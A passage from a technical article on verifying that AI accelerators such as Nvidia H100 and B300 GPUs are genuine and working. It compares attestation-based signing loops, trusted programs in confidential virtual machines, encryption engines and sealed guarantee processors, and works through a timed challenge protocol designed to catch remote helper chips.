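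Suppose the network has 1,000 nodes and the average honest node publishes one block in some period. With exponentially distributed waits, the luckiest node will publish about five. If the broken nodes publish five each, they outproduce the rest once they make up more than a sixth of the network. With a million nodes, the luckiest publishes eight or nine blocks, and about a tenth of the network is enough. In general, the fraction needed shrinks in proportion to log log n / log n, where n is the number of nodes. In Bitcoin, the threshold is half of the computing power, whatever the size of the network.

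Chen and colleagues call the fraction very small for large networks, but it falls slowly as the network grows. Luck also evens out over time. If the average node has published ten blocks, the luckiest of 1,000 has about 21, and the attacker needs nearly a third of the nodes. Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to raise the threshold. One is to make the waits more similar, though more nodes would then finish at the same time and create competing blocks. The other is to reject blocks from a certain fraction of the fastest nodes, even though some are honest.

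### Counting instructions instead of seconds

An enclave can attest to work as well as to waiting. *Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, He and colleagues, 2017) showed how to run an ordinary proof of work inside an enclave to keep specialised mining chips out. A custom chip might compute the hashes far faster, but only hashes computed inside the enclave count. The same rule would exclude a helper from an accelerator test, however fast the helper was.

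Zhang and colleagues went further and let miners do any useful computation. In their system, REM, a customer supplies a program, such as a protein-folding simulation, and a miner runs it in an enclave. Each instruction has a tiny chance, d, of winning the right to add a block. Drawing a random number for every instruction would be far too slow, so the enclave counts the instructions in a task of around ten seconds and draws once. A task of n instructions wins with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is close to nd when that chance is small. For example, if d is one in ten trillion, a task of 30 billion instructions wins 0.3% of the time. If the task wins, the enclave signs the new block.

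The count must be accurate even though the miner controls the operating system and may have written the program. The processor's built-in performance counters are unreliable here because the operating system can change them and they keep running while an enclave is paused, so REM adds the counting to the program itself. A tool divides the program's code into blocks that always run from start to finish, and inserts an instruction at the start of each block that adds the block's length to a running total. The total is kept in a register that the rest of the program isn't allowed to use. Counting at the start of a block stops a program from jumping into the middle to collect the credit.

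Several restrictions protect the total. The program can't modify its own code, can run only one thread, and can be entered only through a small trusted wrapper that reads the total and draws the random number. Zhang and colleagues didn't implement a further check on jumps within the program because they expected to take it from existing tools.

The other nodes also need evidence that an unfamiliar program counts correctly. They all trust one program, a compliance checker whose hash is fixed in advance, because publishing every program for inspection would overload the blockchain. The checker runs in an enclave on the miner's chip, inspects the customer's program and signs a statement that it obeys the rules. A winning block contains this statement and the customer program's own attestation. Both must come from the same chip, because otherwise one broken chip could approve programs that break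 the rules for use on any number of intact chips.

Zhang and colleagues tested REM on a desktop Intel processor with protein folding, a machine-learning classifier, data compression and repeated hashing. The programs ran 5.8% to 14.4% slower than normal. For long calculations, the enclave itself accounted for less than 1%. Most of the slowdown came from counting instructions, which takes longer in programs with many jumps. REM was the first full implementation of a blockchain backed by SGX, and it shows that a processor can attest to arbitrary work with a modest slowdown, at least for single-threaded programs.

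To limit the damage from broken chips, REM compares each miner's block count with what the fastest honest processor would probably have won by then, and rejects a new block if the miner is too far ahead. In 1,000 simulated runs of 60 days, the fastest honest processor won about one block an hour. A broken chip that published as many blocks as the rule allowed initially won about 27% more. Its lead fell below 10% within 55 blocks. In the long run, the lead approaches 0.6%, and the rule also rejects about 0.6% of the honest processor's blocks.

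This works well for a cryptocurrency, where the threat is a chip that claims to have done far more work than any real chip could. It wouldn't help against a dead accelerator, because the owner wants to claim only as much work as a healthy one does, and the rule is designed to allow that.

### Certified execution

The idea of a chip that certifies its own computations is older than SGX. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) called it certified execution in *Controlled Physical Unknown Functions*. They wanted people to be able to sell spare computing time to strangers, who would need proof that the seller had run their program.

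Their chip contains a PUF that software can reach only through fixed control logic. Let f be the PUF and h a public hash function. When a program asks for a secret, the control logic returns

h(h(program), f(challenge)).

Suppose Alice wants Bob's computer to run a long calculation. She already knows the PUF's answer to one challenge, so she can work out the secret her program will receive. Her program does the calculation and returns the result with an authentication code made from the secret. If Bob alters the program, its hash changes, the chip returns a different secret, and the code doesn't match. Bob can't ask the PUF for the answer directly either, because the control logic doesn't let programs choose which answer they get.

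In SGX, the program creates a key and the chip certifies it. Here the chip mixes the program's identity into the key, so any other program gets the wrong key. An accelerator's maker could do this with an ordinary identity key in place of the PUF, though Alice would have to share a secret with the maker or the chip.

Gassend and colleagues suggest running the calculation either entirely on the secure chip or on a faster, insecure chip that the secure one supervises "in a highly interactive way", but they give a protocol only for the first. They also note that the result is easier to trust if the processor and memory are on the same chip as the PUF, because tampering with either would then affect the PUF.

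### Moving the boundary around an accelerator

Supervision is the closer match for most accelerators, because the identity key and the arithmetic units are in separate parts of the chip, but it is the harder case. If an SGX enclave on the host's CPU sends matrices to the accelerator and signs the product, the owner can redirect the matrices to a helper, as in the naive protocol. The enclave can detect the helper only if it exchanges messages with the accelerator so often that the longer trip causes a measurable delay, as in SAGE.

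To avoid the timing problem, the maker has to put the arithmetic units and their memory inside the protected boundary, which confidential computing on recent GPUs does to some extent. The test could then run in one piece:

1. The protected program receives the challenge c and nothing else.
2. It computes the result R from c, as in the naive protocol.
3. It signs c and R with a key that no other program can use.
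4. The verifier checks the signature, the program's hash and the time.

A dead board can't complete the second step, so it never reaches the third. The helper can compute R, but the program on the dead board has no input through which the owner could supply it. The verifier also needs much less precise timing than it does with the signing loop. If honest chips take ten seconds and the verifier allows eleven, a somewhat slow accelerator would pass, but a helper would gain nothing from the extra second. The verifier should still use its own clock, because SGX's one-second clock is too coarse to measure performance well and would be one more component to trust.

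The verifier wouldn't necessarily have to recompute R. In REM, nobody repeats the useful work, because they rely on the enclave's signature instead. An accelerator could similarly report the work it does for its owner, such as training a model, instead of interrupting that work for an artificial test. Counting might even add less overhead than on a CPU. The sizes of the matrices determine the number of multiplications in their product, so the program could add one number to its total for each product. But REM protects its total partly by allowing only one thread, and an accelerator runs hundreds of thousands.

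This simple design depends entirely on the boundary around the protected program. An owner who can make the program sign a false R needs to do so only once per test. The owner can then wait ten seconds before sending it, and the verifier will receive exactly what a healthy chip would have sent. A signing loop holds up better against an owner who can make the key sign any message but can't copy the key, because a helper still loses a round trip at every step. Running the loop inside the protected program would combine the two defences, so an owner who got past the program's protection would still have to overcome the delay.

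A single compromised accelerator would do less damage than a compromised chip does in PoET. The verifier asks for an answer from a particular board, so a stolen key lets the owner lie only about that board. An owner with 100 dead boards would have to compromise all 100. This protection disappears if the verifier accepts an anonymous signature that could have come from any chip of the same type, or one chip's approval of a program running on another. It also disappears if the flaw is in the program or the chip's design, because the same attack would then work on every board.

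## What today's accelerators allow

Key-dependent reads, step-by-step signatures and trusted programs all need a key that the chip's owner can't read. Whether an existing accelerator can support them depends on which part of the chip can reach the key, how quickly that part responds, and what it signs. Nvidia's recent GPUs can already run a version of the trusted-program method. A fast signing loop would need new firmware, which only Nvidia can issue.

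### Where the identity key sits

Every H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation, has its own elliptic-curve key pair. Nvidia burns the private key into fuses on the chip during manufacture, keeps the public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). The key pair supports confidential computing, which lets a customer run programs on a rented machine without the machine's operator reading or altering the data.

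Besides its arithmetic units, a GPU has several small management cores, and Nvidia has published little about what each one does. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, inferred their roles by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents. They conclude that only one core, SEC2, can read the identity key. According to the patents, SEC2 also produces attestation reports, but speakers at an Nvidia conference said that another core, the Foundation Security Processor, does this. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both cores are inside the trusted part of the chip. However, it leaves the speed of the signing core unknown, which matters for a timed test.

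The identity key signs little besides a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The chip derives the attestation key at each full reset from a fused secret and the hashes of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, and uses its own copy of the root so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one.

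Blackwell GPUs use the same attestation software and return the same results as Hopper, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. The Ampere generation before Hopper, which includes the A100 that Ivanov and colleagues used for SAGE, had only a proof of concept, according to a developer-forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*. SPDM is the industry protocol a device uses to prove its identity and agree on encryption keys with its host. For the newer Rubin generation, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes SPDM attestation in the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network card. Rubin GPUs probably use it too.

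AMD and Google don't seem to have published a comparable account of the keys in their accelerators, so a verifier would have to get the details from the companies. AMD's server processors can act as protected hosts for Nvidia's GPUs. Researchers have also designed confidential computing for Graphcore's processors and for neural processing units. Gu and colleagues note that neural processing unit hardware is generally easier to customise.

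### What a report signs

To request a report, the caller sends a random value of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a report that contains this value, 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and the versions of the driver and start-up firmware. The GPU signs all of it with the attestation key. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

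The GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the program on the compute cores, whereas an SGX quote contains the hash of the protected program. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists results such as the driver and firmware versions, whether the hashes match the reference values, and whether the random value matches. Nvidia says the purpose is to prove that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. A GPU running a performance test would therefore produce much the same report as an idle one.

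According to Nvidia's *Attestation* guide, attestation requires an H100 or later, a suitable driver, and a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's CPU encrypts so that the operator can't read it. A remote verifier can't query the GPU directly, so software in this virtual machine passes the verifier's random value to the GPU and returns the GPU's report. The owner can delay or refuse the request but can't forge the report.

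*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that attesting a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX technology together with its H200 GPU took about 1.16 seconds, of which the GPU's own signature was only a part. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so there has been little reason to make it faster.

The online checking services aren't built for rapid use either. Nvidia's service stores each random value for 24 hours and rejects it if the same device submits it again. Intel's service forwards evidence from H100 and B200 GPUs to Nvidia, and its random value may expire if Nvidia responds slowly (Intel, 2026). A test that needs many reports should check the signatures locally, which Nvidia's tools allow.

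### Methods that need only software

A program on the compute cores can't use the identity key, because only SEC2 can access it. But the program can pass a result to the host, where the driver requests a report and supplies a digest of the result in place of the usual random value. The GPU signs the digest because it is indistinguishable from a random number. Existing GPUs can therefore run a signing loop, in which each block of computation depends on the signature over the previous block's result.

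If each report takes 1.16 seconds, the loop would be very slow. If honest machines also vary by 2%, the verifier must allow 23 ms of slack per step, which is enough for a round trip to a helper about 2,300 km away. A round trip between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen takes 25 ms, so each block would have to take less than 25 ms to catch even a very fast helper in Shenzhen answering for a board in Kuala Lumpur. The arithmetic units would then be idle about 98% of the time, so the test would measure almost nothing about the accelerator's speed.

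The trusted-program method suits today's hardware much better. The verifier takes the customer's role, and the chip's owner is the untrusted operator. The test could run as follows.

1. The verifier prepares a virtual machine that contains the test program and the GPU driver but has no way to log in.
2. The owner starts it. The virtual machine creates a signing key, and the host's CPU signs a report containing the hash of the virtual machine's contents and the public half of the key.
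3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report and certificates, and agrees on encryption keys with it.
4. The verifier sends c. The virtual machine sends the test to the GPU over the encrypted channel, and the GPU returns R in the same way.
5. The virtual machine signs c, R and the GPU's identity. The verifier checks the signatures, the result and the time.

A helper can't deliver R, because the virtual machine accepts only results that arrive under the keys it shares with the named GPU. If the owner attaches the helper directly, the helper's certificate shows that it is a different chip.

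The owner must not be able to enter the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that many data centres manage their machines with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system also hashes the running application and releases its secrets only if the hash is on an approved list.

Confidential mode also slows the chip: in tests with a small language model, an H200 produced 35% to 63% fewer words per second than in normal mode, with larger losses on small batches. Nvidia attributes much of the slowdown to the encryption needed each time the host launches a piece of work. A test that launches one long program should slow down much less, but a signing loop that returns to the host at every step would incur this delay every time.

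The main weakness is that the host's CPU attests to the result. Gu and colleagues list attacks on both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. An owner who compromises one host could make it sign false results for any number of broken boards whose security cores still work. Gu and colleagues also found that some control data between the driver and the GPU is unprotected, so an attacker on the host can reorder, repeat or drop commands, even though the commands themselves are encrypted. A verifier who recomputes R would notice if this corrupted the calculation.

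### What new firmware could add

Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so nobody else can add functions to the security cores. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small programmable cores, and that one of them, the GPU System Processor, can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers.

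New firmware could use such a core as a fast key unit. The compute cores would write a digest to an agreed place in GPU memory. The small core would watch it, compute an HMAC of the digest and write back the result, without involving the host. If this took ten microseconds, a test with 36-microsecond blocks would keep the arithmetic units busy almost 80% of the time. Blocks of that length are just short enough to detect a helper twice as fast in another server of the same data centre. Nobody has published a measurement of such a function, and a full signature would take longer than an HMAC.

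Firmware could also hash the program on the compute cores and add that hash to the signed report. The verifier could then rely on the GPU to identify the program, and a compromised host CPU could no longer make a dead board appear functional. For this to work, the firmware would also have to sign the result and ensure that only the hashed program could supply it.

A fast key function would take more work than ping checks, because it needs careful timing and must stay secure against an owner who can send it any input. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that ping checks based on existing attestation features would be feasible in about a year and cost less than $1 million in firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements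 About AI Development*, estimated two to four years for ping-based tracking.

### Short-lived keys

Key operations can be much faster if the key leaves the security core. At the start of a test, firmware could derive a one-time key, k, from a fused secret and the challenge, as in the HMAC version of the checksum loop, but then put k in GPU memory. The compute cores could use k in every pass of the loop without waiting for the security core.

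But any software that can read k can send it to a helper, so splitting the work adds only one round trip, as it did with the secret seed. In normal mode, the host's administrator can read GPU memory freely, so the owner could export k within milliseconds.

Confidential mode blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory, which can cover about 90% of the total. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) explains that the H100 protects this region with access control and does not encrypt the memory inside its package. This doesn't stop a program on the compute cores from reading k and copying it out, so firmware would have to release k only to the verifier's own program. That would make the test a trusted-program test, and the keyed loop would add little.

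Nvidia's chips already use short-lived keys. When an H100 starts in confidential mode, the driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different channels. The driver holds a copy of every key, so an owner who controls the driver has them all. The keys disappear when the GPU resets, and Nvidia advises users to keep the driver's state loaded to avoid losing them in normal use.

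Replacing k often would limit the damage from a leak. Firmware could issue a new key every millisecond, deriving each one from the loop's latest result. An exported key would then be useful for only a millisecond, and the helper would need a round trip to get the next one, which makes this an ordinary delay test with one-millisecond steps.

### Encryption engines as key operations

Small security cores are far too slow for a test that binds by data volume, but accelerators already have hardware that applies a secret key to large amounts of data. Nertney describes AES encryption engines on every path into and out of the H100. Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. One Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, also encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips.

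Suppose the test fills memory with pseudo-random data, passes it through such an encryption engine and uses the output in the next calculation. A helper would need that output from the key holder, so gigabytes would have to cross the link at every step. If the engine is on the memory path, the key operation also fails on a board whose memory is dead or missing.

The engine's position determines which helpers the test can catch. An engine on a link can't process data faster than the link, so a helper at the other end can keep up. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's memory speed as about 3 TB/s and its NVLink speed as 0.9 TB/s. At those rates, 80 GB takes 27 ms through an engine on the memory path but 89 ms over NVLink. Only an engine on the memory path leaves a margin against a helper in the same rack, though an NVLink engine would still catch a helper in another data centre.

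Existing engines have three other obstacles.

- A memory engine encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back, so the compute cores see only the original data. The test would need a way to read the encrypted version. If the engine has a bypass, firmware might provide this, but otherwise it needs new silicon.
- The driver knows the keys for the engines that copy data to and from the host. The security core would have to load a key that neither the driver nor the compute program can read.
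- The AES-GCM mode that Nvidia uses on its links generates a stream of key-dependent bytes and XORs it with the data. The stream doesn't depend on the data, so the key holder can start sending it before the helper has computed anything. The volume still has to cross the link, but the engine must never repeat a stream, because the helper could keep a copy of the old one.

The engines would not take up much of the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all of its memory traffic about 11%. These rough figures assume 75 simple operations per byte, and dedicated circuits might be more efficient. A memory engine with a protected key and a way to read its output looks like the best hardware change for defending against a helper in the same rack.

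### Guarantee processors

Other proposals add a new processor to hold the key and watch the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, called FlexHEG. Each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a small, openly documented computer between the chip and the outside world. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the system erases the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

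This would prevent the split by controlling the accelerator's connections. If the guarantee processor holds the identity key and carries all of the accelerator's traffic, it can block all other traffic during the test, including an answer from a helper. The verifier would have to trust the seal, but not the accelerator's own firmware.

Petrie and Aarne describe several kinds of seal. One wraps the hardware in a conductive mesh and measures its electrical properties, with a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off. Another derives the secret key from the mesh itself, as a PUF does, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single B200 GPU. A seal around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but one failed accelerator might force someone to break the seal.

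The time needed to add the new processor depends on how closely it is integrated. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading accelerator designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their rough guess is that buyers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support.

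Adding a device to existing accelerators would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart believe developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The device could replace the network card, as Amazon's own cards already do in some Nvidia racks, or use a spare PCIe slot to read the GPU's memory directly. Confidential computing currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory this way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the strongest versions of these external devices would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

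A device fitted to an accelerator later can again separate the identity key from the chip that does the work. Its key identifies only the device, so an owner could move it from a dead board to a working one. To prevent this, the installer would have to record the accelerator's own identity key, test that the accelerator works, and seal the two together. Checking labels isn't enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China.

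The table compares the options. Physical theft of the key threatens all of them, and the weaknesses listed are in addition to that.

| Method | Hardware support needed | Available now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing loop with attestation reports | Hopper or Blackwell GPU and a confidential virtual machine | Yes, with software alone | Up to a second per step, so it catches only very distant helpers |
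| Signing loop with a fast key function | A programmable core that can reach a secret key and GPU memory | Needs new firmware from the manufacturer | A faster helper in the same rack can pass |
| Key-dependent reads with a short-lived key | A secret from which firmware can derive a new key for each test | Needs new firmware | Software that reads the key can export it |
| Key-dependent reads with a key unit beside the compute cores | A fast keyed function that the cores can call directly | Needs new silicon | Can't exclude a faster helper in the same rack by delay alone |
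| Trusted program in a confidential virtual machine | Hopper or Blackwell GPU and a suitable host CPU | Yes, with software alone | One broken host CPU can vouch for many dead boards |
| Trusted program that the GPU identifies itself | Firmware that hashes the program and signs its result | Needs new firmware | A flaw in the firmware affects every GPU of that type |
| Bulk data through a memory encryption engine | An engine with a protected key and readable output | Needs new silicon, or firmware if the engine has a bypass | No existing engine is known to offer this |
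| Guarantee processor added to existing boards | A sealed device in a network-card or PCIe slot | Not yet; under two years for one version | The owner may move the device to another accelerator |
| Guarantee processor built into the chip | New accelerator design and a tamper-responding enclosure | Not yet; 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips | Older chips remain in use without it |

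## A complete challenge, run and checked

If Nvidia issued the firmware that a fast signing loop needs, a verifier could run the whole test on a current accelerator such as the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU. Nobody seems to have built this protocol, so the timings here are calculated from published specifications.

### Choosing the numbers

Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX B300, a server with eight of these GPUs, lists 2.1 TB of GPU memory and 62 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or about 262 GB and 7.75 TB/s per GPU. For 16-bit arithmetic, the format used below, Nvidia's comparison of server boards lists 36 petaflops (36 million billion operations a second) for eight B300s. That figure is for a mode that skips zeros, and without it each GPU reaches about 2.25 petaflops. Programs rarely reach these peak rates, so the table uses 80% of them.

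| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory filled with random data | 248 GB | Leaves about 14 GB for the program |
| Memory region read in each step | 12.4 GB | 2 ms |
| Matrix work in each step | Four products of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | About 2.5 ms |
| Hashing the products | 1.1 GB | About 0.5 ms |
| Block time, t | 5 ms | Sum of the three times above |
| Key operation, s | 1 ms | Assumption |
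| Steps, N | 2,000 | |
| Honest time | 12 s | 2,000 × 6 ms |
| Tolerance, D | 0.17 s | 1% of the honest time, plus 50 ms for the network |

The 1 ms key operation is optimistic. *ExclaveFL* (2024) reports that producing a signed report took 4 ms on a cloud machine's virtual security chip and just under 7 ms on the security processor in an AMD server CPU. At 7 ms, the chain would last 24 seconds and the B300 would be idle for more than half that time. Today's GPU reports can't be used here because the time they take varies too much. Schambach and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 31 ms, six times the length of a whole block.

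The hashing has to happen on the GPU. A CPU took 687 ms to hash 1 GB in the *ExclaveFL* test, while the B300's compute cores can hash thousands of pieces at once and then hash the results together.

The best guide for setting the tolerance is the keyless checksum that Ivanov and colleagues ran on an A100. Its running time had a standard deviation of 0.18%. If a B300 is equally steady, a 1% allowance is more than five standard deviations, so an honest chip would almost never be late by chance. The allowance also covers small differences in temperature, but a chip that runs 2% slow will miss the deadline.

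Shorter blocks would catch closer helpers, but with t = 1 ms the accelerator would be idle half the time.

### The run

The key function here is the VRF, so the owner can't sign the same result again in search of an easier next step.

1. Before any test, the verifier checks the chip's certificates and records the public half of its identity key, since the attestation key changes with the firmware. It also runs the chain a few times under supervision to learn this chip's normal speed.
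2. The verifier sends a random seed, different for every chip. The GPU fills 248 GB by encrypting each block's address with the seed, twenty times over. This takes about two seconds, and the verifier doesn't time it.
3. After a random wait, the verifier sends the challenge c and starts the clock. The key unit applies the VRF to c to get σ₀.
4. In each step i, from 1 to 2,000, σᵢ₋₁ selects 12,400 blocks of 1 MB scattered through the memory. The GPU reads them, combines them with XOR into eight matrices, and multiplies the matrices in pairs. It hashes c, i, σᵢ₋₁ and the products to get hᵢ, and the key unit applies the VRF to hᵢ to get σᵢ.
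5. The GPU builds a Merkle tree over the 2,000 pairs of hᵢ and σᵢ and returns the root, signed with the identity key. The verifier stops the clock.
6. The verifier picks 90 steps at random and asks for them. The chip returns each one's record, the record before it, and the hashes that connect them to the root.

Filling the memory before the clock starts matters because the fill doesn't need the key. If the fill were timed, a fast helper could save up to two seconds on it and use them for round trips. Monfared and colleagues also separate the two stages in their memory test, and they wait a random time, up to 120 seconds, between challenges so that the GPU has to keep the data in place.

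The twenty encryptions guard against a board with missing memory. If the data took only one encryption to generate, a B300 could, by a rough count, regenerate it at about 2.5 TB/s while reading, when its arithmetic units are nearly idle. A board missing a quarter of its memory would then finish on time. With twenty encryptions, a board can hide the loss of only about 2% of its memory.

### How far away a helper can be

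Each step sends only a hash and a short reply between the machines, so the delay inequality only compares the round trip with the time a helper saves on each block plus D/N (0.085 ms here). An identical B300 saves no time. Nvidia lists 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 4 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic for a Rubin GPU, so a Rubin would do the whole block in about half the time.

| Helper | Time saved per block | Longest round trip that passes | Distance beyond which the test catches the split |
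|---|---|---|---|
| Another B300 | 0 | 0.085 ms | 9 km |
| One Rubin GPU | 2.5 ms | 2.6 ms | 260 km |
| Any number of GPUs, infinitely fast | 5 ms | 5.1 ms | 510 km |

The round trip between a dead board in Kuala Lumpur and a helper in Shenzhen takes 25 ms. The answer arrives after 62 seconds if the helper is a B300 and after 57 seconds if it is a Rubin, so both miss the 12.17-second deadline.

A cautious verifier should use the last row, because four GPUs can each compute one of four matrix products and several GPUs can share the reading. The 9 km in the top row also depends on the two B300s being equally fast. Nvidia's figures for the same GPU in its GB300 rack are 3% higher for memory and 11% higher for 16-bit arithmetic. A helper from such a rack would save about 0.36 ms per block and could be 45 km away.

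Most of the tolerance grows with the length of the test, so a chain ten times as long would reduce these distances by only about 2 km. A helper in the same building passes at any of these speeds.

### Checking the work

The chip can send all 2,000 records instead of only the requested ones, since they take up about 224 kilobytes, and the verifier can check every signature in about a second. But valid signatures don't show that anyone did the work. A dead board can sign a random hᵢ at each step, which takes two seconds for the whole chain, then wait ten seconds before answering. Its signatures will be valid and correctly chained, and its answer will arrive at the expected time.

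The verifier therefore recomputes the 90 steps it picked. It first fills its own accelerator's memory from the same seed, which takes two seconds. For each step, it uses the previous signature to find the blocks, repeats the matrix work and compares the hash. The 90 steps take less than half a second, so one accelerator could check about 34,000 tests a day. Recomputing every step would cut that to about 7,000.

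If a fraction f of the steps is false, each random check misses with probability 1 − f, so q checks catch at least one false step with probability

1 − (1 − f)^q.

With f = 5% and q = 90, this is 99%. The same formula appears in *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022), where a customer re-runs a sample of a contractor's results. The customer divides the work into equal stretches and samples one result at random from each, which prevents the checks from bunching by chance.

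With the dead board alone, every step is false (f = 100%), so one check is enough to detect it. An owner with a Rubin in Shenzhen could mix genuine and invented steps. A genuine step takes 28.5 ms and an invented one 1 ms, so only about 370 genuine steps fit before the deadline. More than 80% of the chain is then false, and three checks find at least one false step 99.4% of the time.

The 90 checks are needed to catch closer helpers, which have to invent fewer steps. Inventing 5% of the steps saves half a second over the chain, which extends each distance in the table by about 27 km. A helper beyond the extended distance has to invent more than 5%, and the checks catch it at least 99% of the time.

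The verifier has to choose which steps to check after it receives the root. If the owner knew the 90 steps in advance, the distant helper could compute those and the key holder could make up the other 1,910, all in about 4.5 seconds. Once the owner has sent the root, an altered record no longer matches it, because changing a record changes the hashes above it. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) uses the same order for a memory-filling puzzle. It also tolerates a few false blocks, and notes that altering a block after building the tree is pointless because the block would fail when opened.

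Letting a hash of the root choose which steps to check would save a message, but it would also let the owner try again. If 5% of the steps are false, a random choice misses all of them about once in a hundred times. The owner could keep changing the invented output of the last step, at about 1 ms per attempt, until the root selected only genuine steps. This would take about 0.1 seconds on average, which is within the tolerance.

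### Getting the same bits on another machine

A hash comparison works only if the verifier's machine produces exactly the same bits as an honest chip. The memory contents are easy to reproduce because they come from the seed. Arithmetic is harder to reproduce because floating-point addition rounds each result, and different GPUs add in different orders. Monfared and colleagues use these differences to identify a GPU's model. An honest chip could therefore fail because the verifier uses a different model.

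Integer arithmetic doesn't round, but the B300 is slow at it. According to Nvidia's comparison, eight B300s perform 3 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations a second, while eight of the older B200s perform 72 quadrillion. If the test were made of integer products, an owner could use a B200 as a helper that works 24 times as fast as the B300.

The protocol can instead do whole-number work on the floating-point units. If the matrices contain only whole numbers from −32 to 31, no entry of a product exceeds about 8.4 million. A 32-bit floating-point total is exact up to about 16.8 million, so the order of the additions makes no difference. The GPU's faster 8-bit format can't represent all of these numbers, such as 17, so it can't be used as a shortcut.

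*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes another solution, developed for checking AI training. The trainer gives an auditor a log of how numbers were rounded, so that the auditor's GPU can reproduce the trainer's results. If their results differ, they search a Merkle tree of saved states for the step where the difference began. With this method, the test could consist of ordinary AI work, but the logs would have to be stored and sent.

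A verifier without an accelerator could ask for the matrix products themselves and check them with Freivalds' method, as Monfared and colleagues do. To check that A × B = C, the verifier multiplies both sides by a random vector, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. The chance of missing a wrong product is at most 1 in 2 after one round and at most 1 in 32 after the five rounds they use. The products for 90 steps total about 97 GB, but the owner can regenerate them after the timing ends.

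### One accelerator answering for many keys

As with the naive protocol, one working B300 could answer the challenges for a hundred dead boards in the same building if the tests ran one after another.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that, in a peer-to-peer network without a central authority to certify identities, one machine can pose as many except under unrealistic assumptions about the machines' resources and coordination. In the accelerator test, the manufacturer acts as that authority by certifying each key. The certificates prove that there are a hundred separate chips, but not that all of them work.

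Challenging all the keys at once fixes this. The good B300 spends 5 ms on each block and has about 6 ms per step, so it can't run a second chain on time. A Rubin is fast enough to work on two chains in turn, but it has only 288 GB of memory, and each chain needs its own 248 GB because every chip has a different seed. If all the chips had the same seed, one Rubin could answer the challenges for two dead boards. With separate seeds, the verifier has to do an extra two-second fill for each chip it checks.

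Starting the tests within a second of each other is enough, because a helper that finished one chain before beginning the next would be several seconds late. The verifier can do the checking later, since the roots already fix the records.

"All the keys" has to include every key close enough for a helper to serve. Under the cautious assumption in the table, that means every registered chip within about 500 km, which may cover several data centres. Otherwise, the owner could use accelerators at one site to pass the test for another. The owner could also use chips that the verifier doesn't know about, but would need one for each dead board.

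The fill and the chain take an honest owner about 14 seconds, or 0.016% of a day. The full disruption is greater, because the owner has to empty the GPU's memory first and reload it afterwards, and a training job spread over thousands of GPUs would have to stop.

### Reading the results

A failed test does not prove fraud. The table gives the likely causes of four symptoms.

| Symptom | Innocent causes | Guilty causes | Next test |
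|---|---|---|---|
| Late answer | Heat, a power limit, a slow network | A distant helper, or a worn accelerator that the owner reports as healthy | Halve the work in each step |
| Wrong step | Faulty memory, a faulty arithmetic unit, mismatched software | The key holder invented the output | Recompute all the steps and compare the memory blocks they read |
| Occasional lateness | Another job on the GPU, congestion | A helper that is sometimes busy | Repeat at random times, with the GPU idle and the timing server nearby |
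| Lateness only under simultaneous challenge | The building's power or cooling limit | Fewer working accelerators than keys | Vary the number of keys and count the punctual answers |

If an answer arrives late, the verifier can first change the number of steps. The delay will stay the same only if a slow network is the cause.

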